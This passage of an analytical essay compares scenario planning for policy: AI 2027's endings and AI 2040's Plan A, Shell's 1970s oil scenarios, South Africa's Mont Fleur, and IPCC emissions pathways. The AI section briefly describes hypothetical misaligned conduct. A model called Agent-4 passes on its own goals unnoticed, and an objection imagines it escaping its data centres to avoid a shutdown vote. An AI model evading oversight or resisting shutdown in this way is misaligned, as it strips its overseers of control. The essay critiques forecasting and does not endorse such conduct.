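Suppose that, after a vote to slow down, the merger, the training method, peace with China and restraint on the committee each have a 70% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones did. All four then happen in 0.7⁴, or about 24%, of cases, so a committee member who took the published slowdown ending as a forecast of what would follow her vote would be badly misled. The race ending also requires Agent-4 to figure out how to pass on its goals, a problem its makers had failed to solve, and the humans to keep missing the signs. Each ending is one of many possible outcomes, so the gap between them probably exaggerates the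 effect of the vote.

MIRI's reviewer considered only the race ending realistic and wrote that the other contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". On politics, the reviewer expected that a country that stopped to rebuild its models would fall behind, and that if both countries paused, opponents of the pause would take the models elsewhere. The reviewer also expected leaders used to managing people to ask for better oversight without seeing why they needed a fundamentally different kind of AI. Nor did the reviewer think an election would stay so calm while the government controlled such powerful systems.

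Another objection is that Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027*, so it would know that a committee might vote to shut it down and would escape from its data centres beforehand. If so, publishing the scenario makes its slowdown ending less likely. Publication would then change what follows from each option, as well as which option the committee chooses.

Kokotajlo and colleagues concede much of this. In an appendix, they describe the slowdown ending as their best guess at how humanity might muddle through, with the help of luck, rude awakenings and virtuous people winning power struggles. They call its technical assumptions optimistic and write that it isn't a plan to aim for. They and the reviewer differ mainly over how unlikely the ending is. But they also observe that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like it, and ask the companies to write out their own version in ten pages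 or so. This is a fair request, because if the ending looks far-fetched, a company relying on something similar ought to explain which parts it expects to go better.

### A branch the authors recommend

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, likened the slowdown ending to a "hail mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football, and noted a common complaint that *AI 2027* never told anyone what to do. *AI 2040: Plan A* is the answer to that complaint. In it, AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and the new administration has to choose among five plans in 2029:

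| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| A | Makes a deal with China so that both slow down and can check on each other |
| B | Sabotages rival projects to buy time |
| C | Slows down alone and uses up its lead |
| D | Races to superintelligence |
| S | Shuts down the development of advanced AI |

Plan D resembles the race ending of *AI 2027*, and Plan C resembles the slowdown ending. The list of plans partly overlaps with the one for which Ryan Greenblatt, now a co-author of *AI 2040*, published risk estimates in 2025.

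In the deal Scott Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They also track down existing chips (the authors expect them to find about 98.5%) and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. Companies keep training better models, but only up to a ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AIs about as capable as the best humans and set them to work on how to control anything smarter.

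AI 2040 argues that the pause can't last forever. Treaties decay, and chips and algorithms improve until a small laboratory could build something dangerous. A cheating government could also use the missing 1.5% of chips to build a superintelligence in secret, though AI 2040 calculates that this would take more than a decade. The scenario therefore ends the pause around 2040. The exact year is partly a storytelling choice, since Alexander writes that if the AIs of 2040 wanted until 2100 to be sure, people should give them until 2100.

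*AI 2040* switches from recommendation to conditional forecast once the United States adopts the plan, but the two are less cleanly separated than the AI Futures Project suggests. Alexander, who contributed some writing but was giving only his own opinion, describes the premise as an America that makes only good choices, while all other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart America when that benefits them. The forecast therefore depends on unusually good American government for more than a decade after the deal is signed. America has to share out enormous new wealth, for instance, and keep the inspections going through several elections. *AI 2040* argues that politics might improve because trustworthy AI advisers would help voters and officials foresee the results of their decisions.

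The authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%, according to the summary of a July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, about the odds of Russian roulette. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the world both adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe:

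0.05 × 0.85 ≈ 4%, and 0.20 × 0.85 = 17%

Plan A could still be worth pursuing even if it is unlikely to be adopted. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% without the plan and 15% with it. Raising the chance of adoption from 5% to 20% would then cut the overall risk from about 48% to 43%, which is a large reduction when everyone's lives are at stake. The 50% may be too low for Kokotajlo, who thinks it more likely than not that AIs would turn on people under current conditions. The calculation also requires the 15% to be about right, and that figure depends on the same long chain of good decisions.

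The five plans are also less separate than the table suggests. Nate Soares of MIRI, whose reaction Mowshowitz reports, doubted that Plan A would work as written, because he thought people working with AIs on the control problem would probably settle on wrong answers. But he thought trying it might produce evidence that would persuade leaders to switch to Plan S. The authors have some sympathy for Plan S too, but expect that a complete shutdown would be hard to win support for and would not last. If governments can start on one plan and move to another, part of a plan's value is the options it leaves for switching, and a forecast that follows each plan to its end will miss that.

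### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project had another reason for putting its policies into a story. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing any proposal by trying to write a plausible scenario in which the proposal makes the world better. It argues that many proposals fail this test because the writer runs into difficulties that the abstract version had hidden, and that these difficulties show where the proposal needs work.

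Plan A shows how following a policy through time can reveal a flaw. Kokotajlo explained in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox that the plan rests on four principles: governments should gain time, make AI research fully transparent, spread AI widely, and keep the progress reversible. The last principle fixes a problem that the other three alone would cause. If the deal held for some years and then collapsed, companies would have kept building data centres in the meantime, and the world could have ten or even a hundred times more computing power than when the deal began. The race would then resume much faster, so several quiet years would be followed by a much more dangerous crisis. If research sped up in full proportion to a tenfold increase in computing power (it probably wouldn't quite), a year's progress would take about five weeks.

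The AI Futures Project's remedy is that the data centres built under the deal are destroyed if it collapses, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine. This may also give both governments a reason to keep the deal, since whoever breaks it loses an enormous investment. A short policy paper could recommend a pause and miss the problem, because it appears only when somebody asks what happens in the year the pause ends.

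Such scrutiny should also cover whether people would do what the story needs. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project suggested that it counts against a plan if it works only when a major actor behaves very differently from what its incentives would suggest, though a good argument that the actor will do so can overcome that objection. Plan A does fairly well on China, which is losing the race at that point in the story and would gain from an enforced tie. It does worse on the United States, whose foresight Alexander attributes to narrative fiat.

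Scenario scrutiny is weaker when the people who wrote the policy also write the scenario, because they may see the flaws they are prepared to fix and overlook those that would make the policy fail. One reader replied to the AI Futures Project's announcement that it had missed an obvious possibility, that the American government might take over the AI companies. The reader argued that the government has the legal powers, that the companies are unpopular, and that a candidate who promised a takeover could win more support than one who promised a treaty. The reader also doubted that a government convinced of the danger would leave superintelligence in private hands. This seems a serious gap, especially as *AI 2027* had the President consider nationalisation and, in the slowdown ending, carry out a soft form of it. Scenario scrutiny would work better if critics of a policy wrote some of the scenarios.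 The authors say this is rare because it takes a lot of work and wins few arguments.

### Selective optimism

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had helped criticise and improve drafts of Plan A, objected to the framing of the final version. In his essay *Selective Optimism*, as summarised by Mowshowitz, Ngo called the scenario an optimistic forecast and complained that readers can't easily tell which events are goals and which are included for realism. Many others reported the same difficulty.

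In *AI 2040*, only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37. An official might read this as a target, a side effect to prepare for, or a guess that could easily be wrong, and each reading calls for a different response. The same is true of the handover of some government powers to AI around 2040, which Ngo wanted to happen more slowly. *AI 2027* was easier to interpret, at least in the race ending, where everything was meant as a prediction.

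Thomas Larsen, the first-named author of *AI 2040*, answered by pointing to a supplement that shows which parts are aspirational and which are realistic. Mowshowitz defended the scenario by arguing that any story has to follow one path, mixing hope with realism, and that having no story would be far worse. He may be right, but that doesn't answer Ngo's request for labels. The supplement provides them, but Mowshowitz himself says most people who discuss Plan A will never read even the main text, and will know it as a few sentences about slowing down and making a deal with China. Marking each passage in the story itself as a goal or a prediction would have helped more readers.

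Ngo also suggested removing the dates, arguing that people would fixate on 2040 and ignore the details. Mowshowitz disagreed, saying critics would then have attacked the scenario for lacking them. He has a point, because dates let readers check whether the steps could fit into the time available and are needed for the argument over how long a deal can last.

### Stories that divide on something else

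The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) designed its five scenarios of July 2025 differently. It consulted experts and used *morphological analysis*, in which planners list the main uncertainties and the values each could take, then look for combinations that make sense together. CFG's two main uncertainties were the speed of progress and the concentration of control. Two values for each give four combinations, but CFG has five scenarios because its full framework includes more factors. Each scenario then splits into two endings.

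CFG's scenarios are better than *AI 2027* at showing whether a policy suits more than one kind of world. Rules written for a single dominant company, such as *AI 2027*'s OpenBrain, may be useless when a dozen are competing, and a government that had planned only for the first case wouldn't notice. The scenarios are worse at showing what a particular decision would change, because when two of them differ in both speed and concentration, readers can't tell how much either contributed. CFG describes its scenarios as "not predictive" and wants them to highlight plausible paths and critical decision points. This avoids the criticism that *AI 2027* invited by naming a year, but it also makes the scenarios harder to prove wrong.

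The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario about competing superhuman AIs, in which two strong rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain, falls between the two designs. MIRI's reviewer had objected to a single clear leader, expecting the top companies to stay close together. The size of the lead matters a great deal for the committee's vote because slowing down uses it up. In *AI 2027*, a two-month lead was gone by December, and only the merger of computing power made up for the loss. A company with a one-month lead would have half as long to find out what was wrong with its AI. The newer scenario also changes other things, so we can't tell from it exactly how much the closer competition matters, but it is a reason to be wary of applying the lesson of the original vote to a more crowded race.

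*AI Scenarios 2030*, from Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), combines six uncertainties into five narratives, none of which includes any intervention by the UK government. Officials can then add a policy to each narrative and ask how it would fare. This lets the people who will make the decision choose the options, which *AI 2027* couldn't do because its committee is imaginary. But the officials have to work out the consequences themselves. They also can't weight the narratives and add them up into one forecast, because GO-Science designed them to overlap and expects the real future to contain elements of each.

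## Did the Shell and Mont Fleur scenarios change decisions?

Half a century ago, Shell's planners left the company's own choices out of their scenarios, much as GO-Science later left British policy out of its narratives. Each scenario described a world that Shell might have to operate in, and managers then asked how their options would fare there. A policy branch differs because it includes the decision in the scenario itself.

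Scenario planning became famous because it seemed to have prepared Shell for the 1973 oil crisis, when Arab producers cut supplies and the price of oil quadrupled. In 1991 and 1992, South Africans from politics, business and the trade unions used it in an exercise called Mont Fleur. Their scenarios branched on political decisions, including some that participants later helped make.

### Separating the certain from the uncertain

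Pierre Wack, a French economist who led Shell's scenario work in the 1970s, explained the method in two articles for the *Harvard Business Review*. In the first, *Scenarios* (Wack 1985), he argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually fairly accurate. Companies come to trust them, but forecasts assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail just when a big change makes a company's whole strategy obsolete.

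In Wack's alternative, the planner first looks for *predetermined elements*, events that have already happened (or almost certainly will) but whose consequences have yet to unfold. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Allahabad three or four days later. The planner then builds scenarios around whatever is still uncertain.

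He learned this from his own failures. At Shell's French subsidiary, he had combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the liberalisation of the French oil market, into four scenarios. They led only to obvious strategies that contradicted each other. Shell's first company-wide set, in 1971, had the same fault, and top managers could not use it. They regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploring for oil, but they had geological theory to help them judge a drilling site. The scenarios gave them no similar basis for judgement.

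So the team studied the countries that would have to supply the oil. Iran would soon be pumping more oil than it discovered, so it would prefer higher prices to higher output. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but would earn more than its government could usefully spend. According to Wack, no country had both large reserves and a use for all the money. The producers would therefore hold back oil out of self-interest, and a shortage, which had looked like one of several possibilities, now looked predetermined.

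### Testing Shell's plans

In September 1972, the team presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, a disruption came around 1975, when the producers' agreement on prices was due for renegotiation. The three A scenarios differed in whether private enterprise dealt with the shortage, governments stepped in, or nobody solved it. The B family assumed that there would somehow be enough oil.

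The B family of scenarios was meant to show managers what their existing plans assumed. One of these scenarios required three "miracles". First, explorers had to find enough new oil in every region at once, although Shell's staff gave each region only a 30% chance. (If there were five regions with independent odds, the combined chance would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.) Second, producers had to pump as much as their customers wanted. Third, no war or accident could interrupt supplies, because there would be no spare capacity.

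Shell then asked its larger refining and marketing companies to test their strategies against two of the A scenarios, with one B scenario as a check. In 1973, the team added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late. Wack considered them illusions, but they let managers measure *regret*, the cost of having prepared for a shock that didn't arrive.

Suppose a new refinery would lose $300 million if the shock came soon and earn $200 million if it came 15 years late, while not building it would earn nothing either way. These numbers are invented. The worst possible regret is $300 million from building and $200 million from not building, so a manager who wants to keep the worst regret small won't build. A manager who uses probabilities should build only if the chance of an early shock is below 40%.

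Shell's planners avoided giving probabilities, but by 1973 Wack no longer treated the oil disruption as merely plausible. He didn't know when it would come or how far prices would rise, "but we knew it would happen". Scenario planning's most famous success therefore depended on an undated forecast, even though scenario planners usually say they don't make forecasts.

### What changed in managers' minds

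The 1972 meetings were unusually long, the audience was appreciative, and Wack thought he had won over many of the managers. But within months he found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what the managers had heard.

He concluded that managers decide by using a mental model built from experience, and that a scenario changes their behaviour only if it changes that model. In his second article, he wrote that a successful scenario produces "a heartfelt 'Aha'" (quoted in Fosbrook, 2017, *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*). With the 1973 scenarios, the planners therefore gave each part of the company a blunt message, telling the exploration side that it was about to lose most of its concessions and the refiners that they were about to become a low-growth industry. This overturned the comfortable habit of relying on a year or two of normal growth,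 which had always made up for building too much too soon.

Wack reported that this approach worked, but he also wrote that the events of October 1973 convinced any managers who still had doubts. His account is therefore weak evidence that the scenarios changed managers' outlook, since an oil embargo would have changed the outlook of oil executives who had never seen a scenario. Shell's spending before that October is more informative.

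### What Shell did with its money

Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, just after the oil shock, reviewed the company's old scenario books in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022). He found that a Shell forecast from early 1971 had ruled out an oil price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. The highest scenario of January 1973, "Energy Crisis", went up to $6.15, so the scenarios had more than doubled the highest price under consideration. The actual price then reached about twice $6.15.

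The business journalist Art Kleiner gave a more flattering account in strategy+business, writing in *The man who saw the future* that the planners had warned of prices as high as $10. Jefferson had privately guessed $10–12, so he has some motive to point out how far the official figures fell short. But he cites the books by date and page, which makes his version better supported.

In the clearest case of a scenario leading to an investment, the investment failed. One of Shell's 1971 scenarios had coal and nuclear power taking a much larger share of the energy market. Jimmy Davidson, the head of planning at the time, later recalled that his team's work had led directly to the company's investments in both. In 1973, Shell bought half of Gulf Oil's nuclear reactor business at great cost, and it sold its share in 1981 after concluding that the reactor could not be built profitably.

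Jefferson also remembers a success. In 1975, Shell's chemicals business was considering a major expansion because demand seemed to be recovering. He used the medium-term scenarios to help persuade its planners that customers were only refilling their stocks.

In *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (2022), the historian Thomas Turnbull drew on Wack's papers and British government archives and concluded that the forecasts did influence Shell. He points to Shell's purchases of coal mines and a mining group, and to spending on geophysics that helped it discover the North Sea's Brent oil field in 1971. But he dates this diversification to 1967, when Wack's colleague Ted Newland first warned of a coming crisis. If foresight deserves the credit, most of it belongs to Newland's earlier study rather than to the scenarios of 1972 and 1973.

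### Did Shell gain from foresight?

Kleiner thought Shell's scenarios had changed its decisions. He noted that *Forbes* had called Shell the "Ugly Sister" of the big oil companies in the late 1960s because of its weak finances, and that it later became one of the industry's two leaders, alongside Exxon. He gave the energy crisis scenarios part of the credit. But in the same article he wrote that Shell often seemed to ignore the warnings in its scenarios, and that it might have avoided some very expensive investments in the 1970s and 1980s if it had heeded them.

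Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005), two of them Shell economists, also claimed in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* that scenarios gave the company a competitive advantage. Their best example after 1973 is a scenario from the mid-1980s in which oil fell to $18 a barrel by 1986 or 1987, and the price did collapse in 1986. They admitted that the planners underestimated China's rise, the backlash against globalisation and the new scale of terrorism. A list of accurate scenarios can't establish much, because Shell had produced 34 rounds of scenarios and updates by 2013, usually with two or more futures in each, and some were bound to resemble what happened.

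Wilkinson and Kupers, who had both worked at Shell, one of them on the scenario team, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario operation for *Living in the Futures* (2013). They found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies. They still believed that scenarios about a particular project or country had led directly to better decisions, and that the global ones had helped indirectly by making leaders more comfortable with uncertainty and quicker to adapt. For instance, the planners gave Shell's executive committee recession scenarios within days of the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008. But top management had largely ignored the global scenarios of the 1980s, and the scenario operation came close to being shut down at least three times.

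Shell's rivals also saw the crisis coming. Turnbull found that BP gave the British government much the same warning as Shell in 1971, and Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* mentions a BP study that predicted producers would deliberately restrict supply. Kleiner himself wrote that everybody in the industry knew about the danger and nobody was prepared to act. If Shell had an advantage, it was in acting on common knowledge. Showing that would require comparing what Shell and BP built, cancelled and sold between 1972 and 1975. Researchers have since turned to controlled experiments on scenario planning, partly because nobody can rerun the oil crisis without Wack.

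The written sources are also less independent than they seem. Fosbrook traced the popular story of Wack as a visionary to a small network of Shell insiders, editors and ghostwriters. Kleiner wrote the main book about Wack as a corporate heretic and ghostwrote the two other leading books, which appeared under the names of the former Shell planners Peter Schwartz and Arie de Geus. Shell insiders also organised and financed the only public archive of the scenarios.

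### Whose interests do the scenarios serve?

After the 1972 presentation, Shell's management decided to warn the governments of oil-importing countries. For those governments, the A family of scenarios was a set of policy branches, because they could choose whether to intervene in the oil market or leave it to private companies. Shell, which supplied the options, had a great deal at stake.

Turnbull argues that Shell used scenarios to steer Britain's response. The company feared that governments would nationalise more oil or regulate the industry heavily. If importing countries saved energy and developed other fuels, producing countries would lose some of their power, and governments would have less reason to interfere with Shell. Its planners therefore recommended that its customers buy less oil.

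The warnings had a mixed reception. In autumn 1971, Shell's chairman, David Barran, warned the prime minister, Edward Heath. So did Victor Rothschild, Shell's former research director, who now ran Heath's policy staff. But the trade ministry expected prices to fall. By May 1973, Rothschild's staff had written three scenarios of their own, the worst with oil at $9 a barrel, and were studying how to save energy. When Davidson presented Shell's proposals in December, during the crisis, the head of the civil service slept through most of the talk. Wack had already concluded that governments would react only after the event. Turnbull thinks Shell had a slower influence, as its ideas about conservation later helped to justify privatising Britain's energy industries.

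Shell's scenario team generally tried not to favour one future over another. Wilkinson and Kupers warn against pairing a good future with a bad one, because managers learn nothing from a perfect world and would rather not think about a terrible one. But a booklet marking 40 years of scenarios (Shell, 2013) records that the company's chief executive and leadership considered the Blueprints scenario the more sustainable future for the business and beyond.

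Shell later wrote scenarios that begin with a climate goal. Sky, published in 2018, took the aims of the Paris climate agreement as its end point and worked backwards to what would have to change. Horizon, in the 2026 set, does the same for limiting warming to 1.5°C. This reverses Wack's procedure, which started from what the company could not control and left out what anyone wanted.

It also makes the author's interests matter more, because a company that sells oil and gas benefits if a respectable-looking route to 1.5°C allows for a lot of both. Turnbull accuses Shell of professing support for decarbonisation while resisting real limits on its operations, and thinks scenario planning has arguably been part of the pretence since the 1970s. Shell says that the scenarios are not its plans and that decarbonisation depends on governments. In a Shell promotional film, the legal scholar Philip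 Bobbitt says scenario planning is really about the decisions people make now. No oil company can decarbonise the world by itself, but that doesn't make Shell's assumptions neutral. An official who uses Horizon should compare it with routes to the same goal written by people who don't sell fuel.

### Mont Fleur

Scenario planning reached South Africa partly through Wack, who advised the mining company Anglo American after he left Shell. Clem Sunter, an Anglo American executive, described a "high road" that led to a multiracial society and economic growth, and a "low road" on which whites fought to keep apartheid. His 1987 book became a bestseller.

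The Mont Fleur project began in mid-1991, when the economist Pieter le Roux was asked to organise another conference on South Africa's economic future and decided to try something else. He and Vincent Maphai taught at a university aligned with the African National Congress (ANC), the liberation movement negotiating an end to white rule. They wanted emerging leaders to compare possible paths for the country. Adam Kahane, who then worked in Shell's scenario department, recalls in a memoir (Berrett-Koehler) that le Roux asked him to lead the meetings.

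The Mont Fleur participants came from political parties, government departments, trade unions, civic organisations and business, according to the Mail & Guardian. The Daily Maverick names the ANC's Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni and the businessman Christo Wiese as participants, and lists Shell as one of the project's backers. The project's own report, in a Spanish edition from Reos Partners, describes the group as slightly left of centre.

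The group met for three workshops of three days each, as Deeper News (2019) records. It started with thirty stories, merged them into nine, and had four left by the end of the second workshop, according to DNA India's *Flight of the Flamingos*. The four futures follow from three questions, asked in order:

| Question | Future if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Do the parties negotiate a settlement? | Ostrich: an unrepresentative government stays in power |
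| Is the transition quick and decisive? | Lame Duck: a long, weak transition satisfies nobody |
| Are the new government's economic policies sustainable? | Icarus: a popular government overspends and the economy crashes |

If all three answers are yes, the result is Flight of the Flamingos, in which democracy and growth advance slowly and together. Three separate yes-or-no questions would normally give eight futures, but here they give only four because each "no" ends the path. This keeps policy branches from multiplying, but it also makes every "no" look final. In reality, the ANC broke off the talks in June 1992 and returned to them a few months later.

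Mont Fleur also sorted its scenarios into good and bad futures, which Shell's planners tried to avoid doing. Three of the four are warnings, and the fourth is clearly the preferred future. That suits a group trying to agree on a direction, but it makes the exercise closer to advocacy than to a test of options. Icarus was the most pointed warning because it was directed at a movement about to win power and described how that movement's own spending could ruin the country.

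### Did Mont Fleur influence the ANC?

The *Weekly Mail* newspaper published the scenarios, and members of the team presented them to political parties and other groups. Wilkinson and Kupers credit the scenarios with helping to focus the ANC and the outgoing government of F. W. de Klerk on economic development. Kleiner went further, writing that scenario planning played a major role in South Africa's peaceful transition.

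Later events fit the claim about economic policy. Manuel became finance minister in 1996, and that year the government adopted a programme of smaller deficits and market-friendly reform. Mboweni later ran the central bank. According to the Daily Maverick, the Flamingos scenario was a somewhat accurate forecast of the fiscal prudence and growth of the Mandela and Mbeki years.

But the organisers had tried to invite people who were likely to become leaders. Manuel and Mboweni might have risen to the same posts and made similar choices without attending a workshop. They may also have helped to write Flamingos because they already leaned towards the policies it described.

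Other scenario exercises had a similar message to Mont Fleur's. Foresight for Development's *Scenarios of change in South Africa* recounts that Sunter presented his scenarios to the ANC's leaders before the settlement and that large financial companies sponsored others in the early 1990s. The ANC also faced outside pressure in the same direction. The Soviet Union, the ANC's longtime ally, had collapsed, South Africa borrowed from the International Monetary Fund in 1993, and the currency fell sharply in early 1996, just before the new economic programme.

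These explanations don't exclude a modest role for Mont Fleur. A politician arguing for restraint inside a movement that expects rapid change may find it useful to have a word like "Icarus" that colleagues already know. Kahane's memoir is good evidence of how former opponents came to work together, but not of what the ANC would have done without the workshops. ANC documents from before and after the presentations would be better evidence, especially if they showed that participants changed their positions while similar colleagues who stayed away did not.

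Mont Fleur is credited with both influencing the ANC and predicting what happened. But if the scenarios did persuade the ANC to be prudent, then Flamingos came true partly because people had read it, and its accuracy is weak evidence that the group could predict well.

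## How do climate pathways treat policy, and how were they read?

The Mont Fleur group built its scenarios around decisions that South Africa's leaders might take. For many years, climate researchers instead wrote scenarios in which no government adopted any new climate policy, so that others could measure what a policy would achieve. Many readers mistook the one with the highest emissions for a forecast. The main set of climate scenarios published in 2026 omits these no-new-policy scenarios, and the ones it includes differ in what governments do.

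To make a climate pathway, researchers start with an *integrated assessment model*, which calculates the emissions that follow from assumptions about population, income, technology and policy. The climatologist Stephen Schneider (2006), in *Climate Change*, set out the basic accounting, which he took from Yoichi Kaya:

CO₂ emissions = population × (GDP ÷ population) × (energy ÷ GDP) × (carbon ÷ energy)

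Suppose, with invented numbers, that by 2100 the population grows by a quarter, income per person triples, and the energy needed for each dollar of output halves. If carbon per unit of energy stays the same, emissions will be 1.25 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.875 times today's level. If it falls by 80%, they will be 0.375 times today's level. A climate model then estimates the warming from those emissions. Climate policy works mostly by reducing energy per dollar of output and carbon per unit of energy. But new technology and changing prices also affect both, so it is hard to say what would happen without climate policy.

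### Scenarios without climate policy

The IPCC decided in 1996 to develop a new set of emissions scenarios, and its instructions to the writing team ruled out any that assumed new climate initiatives. The resulting *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) has 40 scenarios from six modelling teams, grouped under four storylines:

| Storyline | The world it describes |
|---|---|
| A1 | Rapid growth and new technology, regions become more alike, and population peaks around 2050 |
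| A2 | Self-reliant regions, slow and uneven progress, and a population that keeps growing |
| B1 | The same population as A1, with more services, cleaner technology and greater equality |
| B2 | Local solutions to social and environmental problems, with moderate growth |

A1 had three versions with different energy sources: A1FI ("fossil intensive"), A1T (mostly non-fossil) and A1B (a balance of the two). Carbon dioxide reached roughly triple its pre-industrial level by 2100 in A1FI and double in B1.

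Analysts wanted no-policy scenarios as a benchmark for new policies, much as the Congressional Budget Office uses its current-law baseline. These scenarios also show how much damage climate change might do if governments ignored it.

But B1 is a strange example of a world without climate policy. Its governments cooperate to make the economy sustainable and spread clean technology, supposedly for reasons other than the climate. The IPCC team admitted that it found strict environmental policies very difficult to separate from climate policies. Girod (2006), in *Why six baseline scenarios?*, interviewed IPCC scenario writers, read the review comments from governments and experts, and compared the scenarios with 75 other baselines. He concluded that emissions in B1 and A1T were too low for scenarios without intervention. A stricter definition of a scenario without climate policy, which excluded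 any measure that concern about the climate could also motivate, would have narrowed the range. An official who measured a climate policy against B1 would find that it achieved little, because B1 already includes many of the emission cuts the policy would produce.

Girod also found that politics affected the number of scenarios. The IPCC used one baseline in 1990 and six in 1992, after governments asked for more. In 2000 the writing team would have recommended a minimum of four scenarios, but the final meeting with governments raised this to six. The team also gave the scenarios no descriptive names, mainly because it feared governments would not agree on them. Girod thought that if B1 had been called "sustainability", users would have seen at once that it wasn't really a baseline.

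### Should the scenarios have had probabilities?

The IPCC gave its scenarios no probabilities. It called the six groups "equally sound", said that none was a best guess, and warned users against deriving a central estimate from them. *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* (van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues, 2008) summarises the dispute that followed. Schneider argued in 2001 that people who have to respond to climate risks need to know how likely the scenarios are, and that if experts didn't estimate this, less informed users would. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied that social systems are fundamentally different from the systems natural scientists study. They argued that when nobody knows how societies will choose, subjective probabilities hide the uncertainty behind expert opinion that only looks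 precise.

Schneider was still making his case in 2006. He pointed out that an asteroid ten kilometres wide would be an unimaginable catastrophe, yet governments don't make it their main concern because they know the chance is about one in 100 million per year. Without similar figures, he argued, a politician can't weigh climate change against housing or health research. He also thought it ridiculous to treat the egalitarian B1 as equally likely as A1FI. When he asked his audiences, no more than half a dozen people out of thousands had ever ranked B1 as more probable. This wasn't a scientific survey, but it shows that people had views on the odds whether or not the IPCC published any.

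A stronger version of the counterargument concerns how people react to information. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, wrote that actions explicitly influenced by information are largely intractable to predict. Governments read emissions forecasts, so these forecasts can affect the emissions they predict.

Schneider was soon proved right about the users. According to van Vuuren and colleagues, Wigley and Raper gave the IPCC's scenarios equal likelihood in 2001 so that they could make probabilistic statements about temperature. Under equal weighting, the probability of a type of society depends on how many scenarios the IPCC happened to include for it. A1 supplies one of the four scenarios in the smaller set and three of the six in the larger one, so its probability would be 25% in the first and 50% in the second. By expanding the set from four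 to six, a meeting of government delegates would have unintentionally doubled A1's probability.

Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that putting odds on the scenarios was hard. Doing so in 2001 meant predicting climate agreements and the price of solar panels decades ahead. In *The worst-case scenario*, published in *Nature* in 2009, Schneider described A1FI as "business as usual". He noted that emissions since 2000 had exceeded even that scenario, but cautioned that such short-term trends can't reliably be extrapolated. Emissions growth slowed soon afterwards, so an expert consensus from those years might well have put too much weight on the top of the range.

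That doesn't justify calling the scenarios equally sound, because the IPCC could have ranked them roughly without assigning percentages. It could have said, for instance, that A1FI was near the upper limit of what its authors considered possible, or that B1 required unusual cooperation. Readers would still have had to estimate the odds themselves, but with better information.

Two proposals avoided the choice between full probabilities and none. Van Vuuren and colleagues calculated probabilities within each storyline but assigned none to the storylines themselves. It is hard to give meaningful odds for economic growth over a century, but easier if one first assumes rapid globalisation. They ran their energy model 750 times with different inputs and found that total emissions over the century could range from 800 to 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon without climate policy. Their forecasts are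 conditional on types of society rather than on individual policies.

The other proposal, made by Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, starts from the decision. They recommended testing each available policy against many futures, finding those in which it fails, and only then asking how likely those futures would have to be to change the decision. For example, a city might be choosing between a sea wall for $1 billion and a higher one for $1.5 billion. If the sea rose a lot, the lower wall would fail, causing $5 billion of damage. The higher wall is worth the extra $0.5 billion if the chance of such a rise is above 0.5 ÷ 5 = 10%. An expert who puts the chance at 20% and one who puts it at 60% can therefore agree to build the higher wall.

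This works well for a harbour engineer, who can't control the world's emissions. Analysts must still use judgement to choose which futures and policies to test, as Lempert and colleagues acknowledge. The approach also doesn't help Schneider's politician much, because comparing climate change with every other use of public money requires at least a rough idea of the odds. But it requires less from forecasters than a full set of probabilities would, and Nakicenovic's co-authorship of the paper shows that he objected to a particular use of probabilities, not to all of them.

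### From storylines to levels of forcing

The next set of scenarios left out the storylines. In the early 2010s, scientists developed four *representative concentration pathways* (RCPs) for climate modellers, choosing them to represent the many emissions scenarios already published. The number in each name (RCP2.6, RCP4.5, RCP6.0 and RCP8.5) is the pathway's *radiative forcing* in 2100, the change that human emissions make to the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre. Some readers have mistaken these numbers for degrees of warming.

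Fixing the forcing lets climate modellers work without settling how society will develop, since a large, poor population and a small, rich one can have similar emissions. But a reader can't tell from a pathway's name, such as "8.5", whether governments have tried to reduce emissions and failed or have never tried.

The *shared socioeconomic pathways* (SSPs), which followed in 2017, brought the stories back as a separate part. Each of the five SSPs describes how population, income and technology develop. Modellers then add whatever climate policy is needed to reach a chosen level of forcing. In SSP2-4.5, for example, a "middle-of-the-road" society limits forcing to 4.5 watts per square metre. In principle, a researcher can isolate the effect of policy by keeping the society the same and changing only the target. The endings of *AI 2027* can't be compared this way because they differ in much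 more than the committee's vote.

In practice, the pathways that climate modellers used most mixed policy and society again. The main five paired SSP1 with a forcing of 1.9 or 2.6, SSP2 with 4.5, SSP3 with 7.0, and SSP5 with 8.5, so only the two SSP1 pathways share a society. Someone who compares SSP1-2.6 with SSP5-8.5 is comparing a strict climate policy with none, but also a society devoted to sustainability with one devoted to fossil fuels.

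### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

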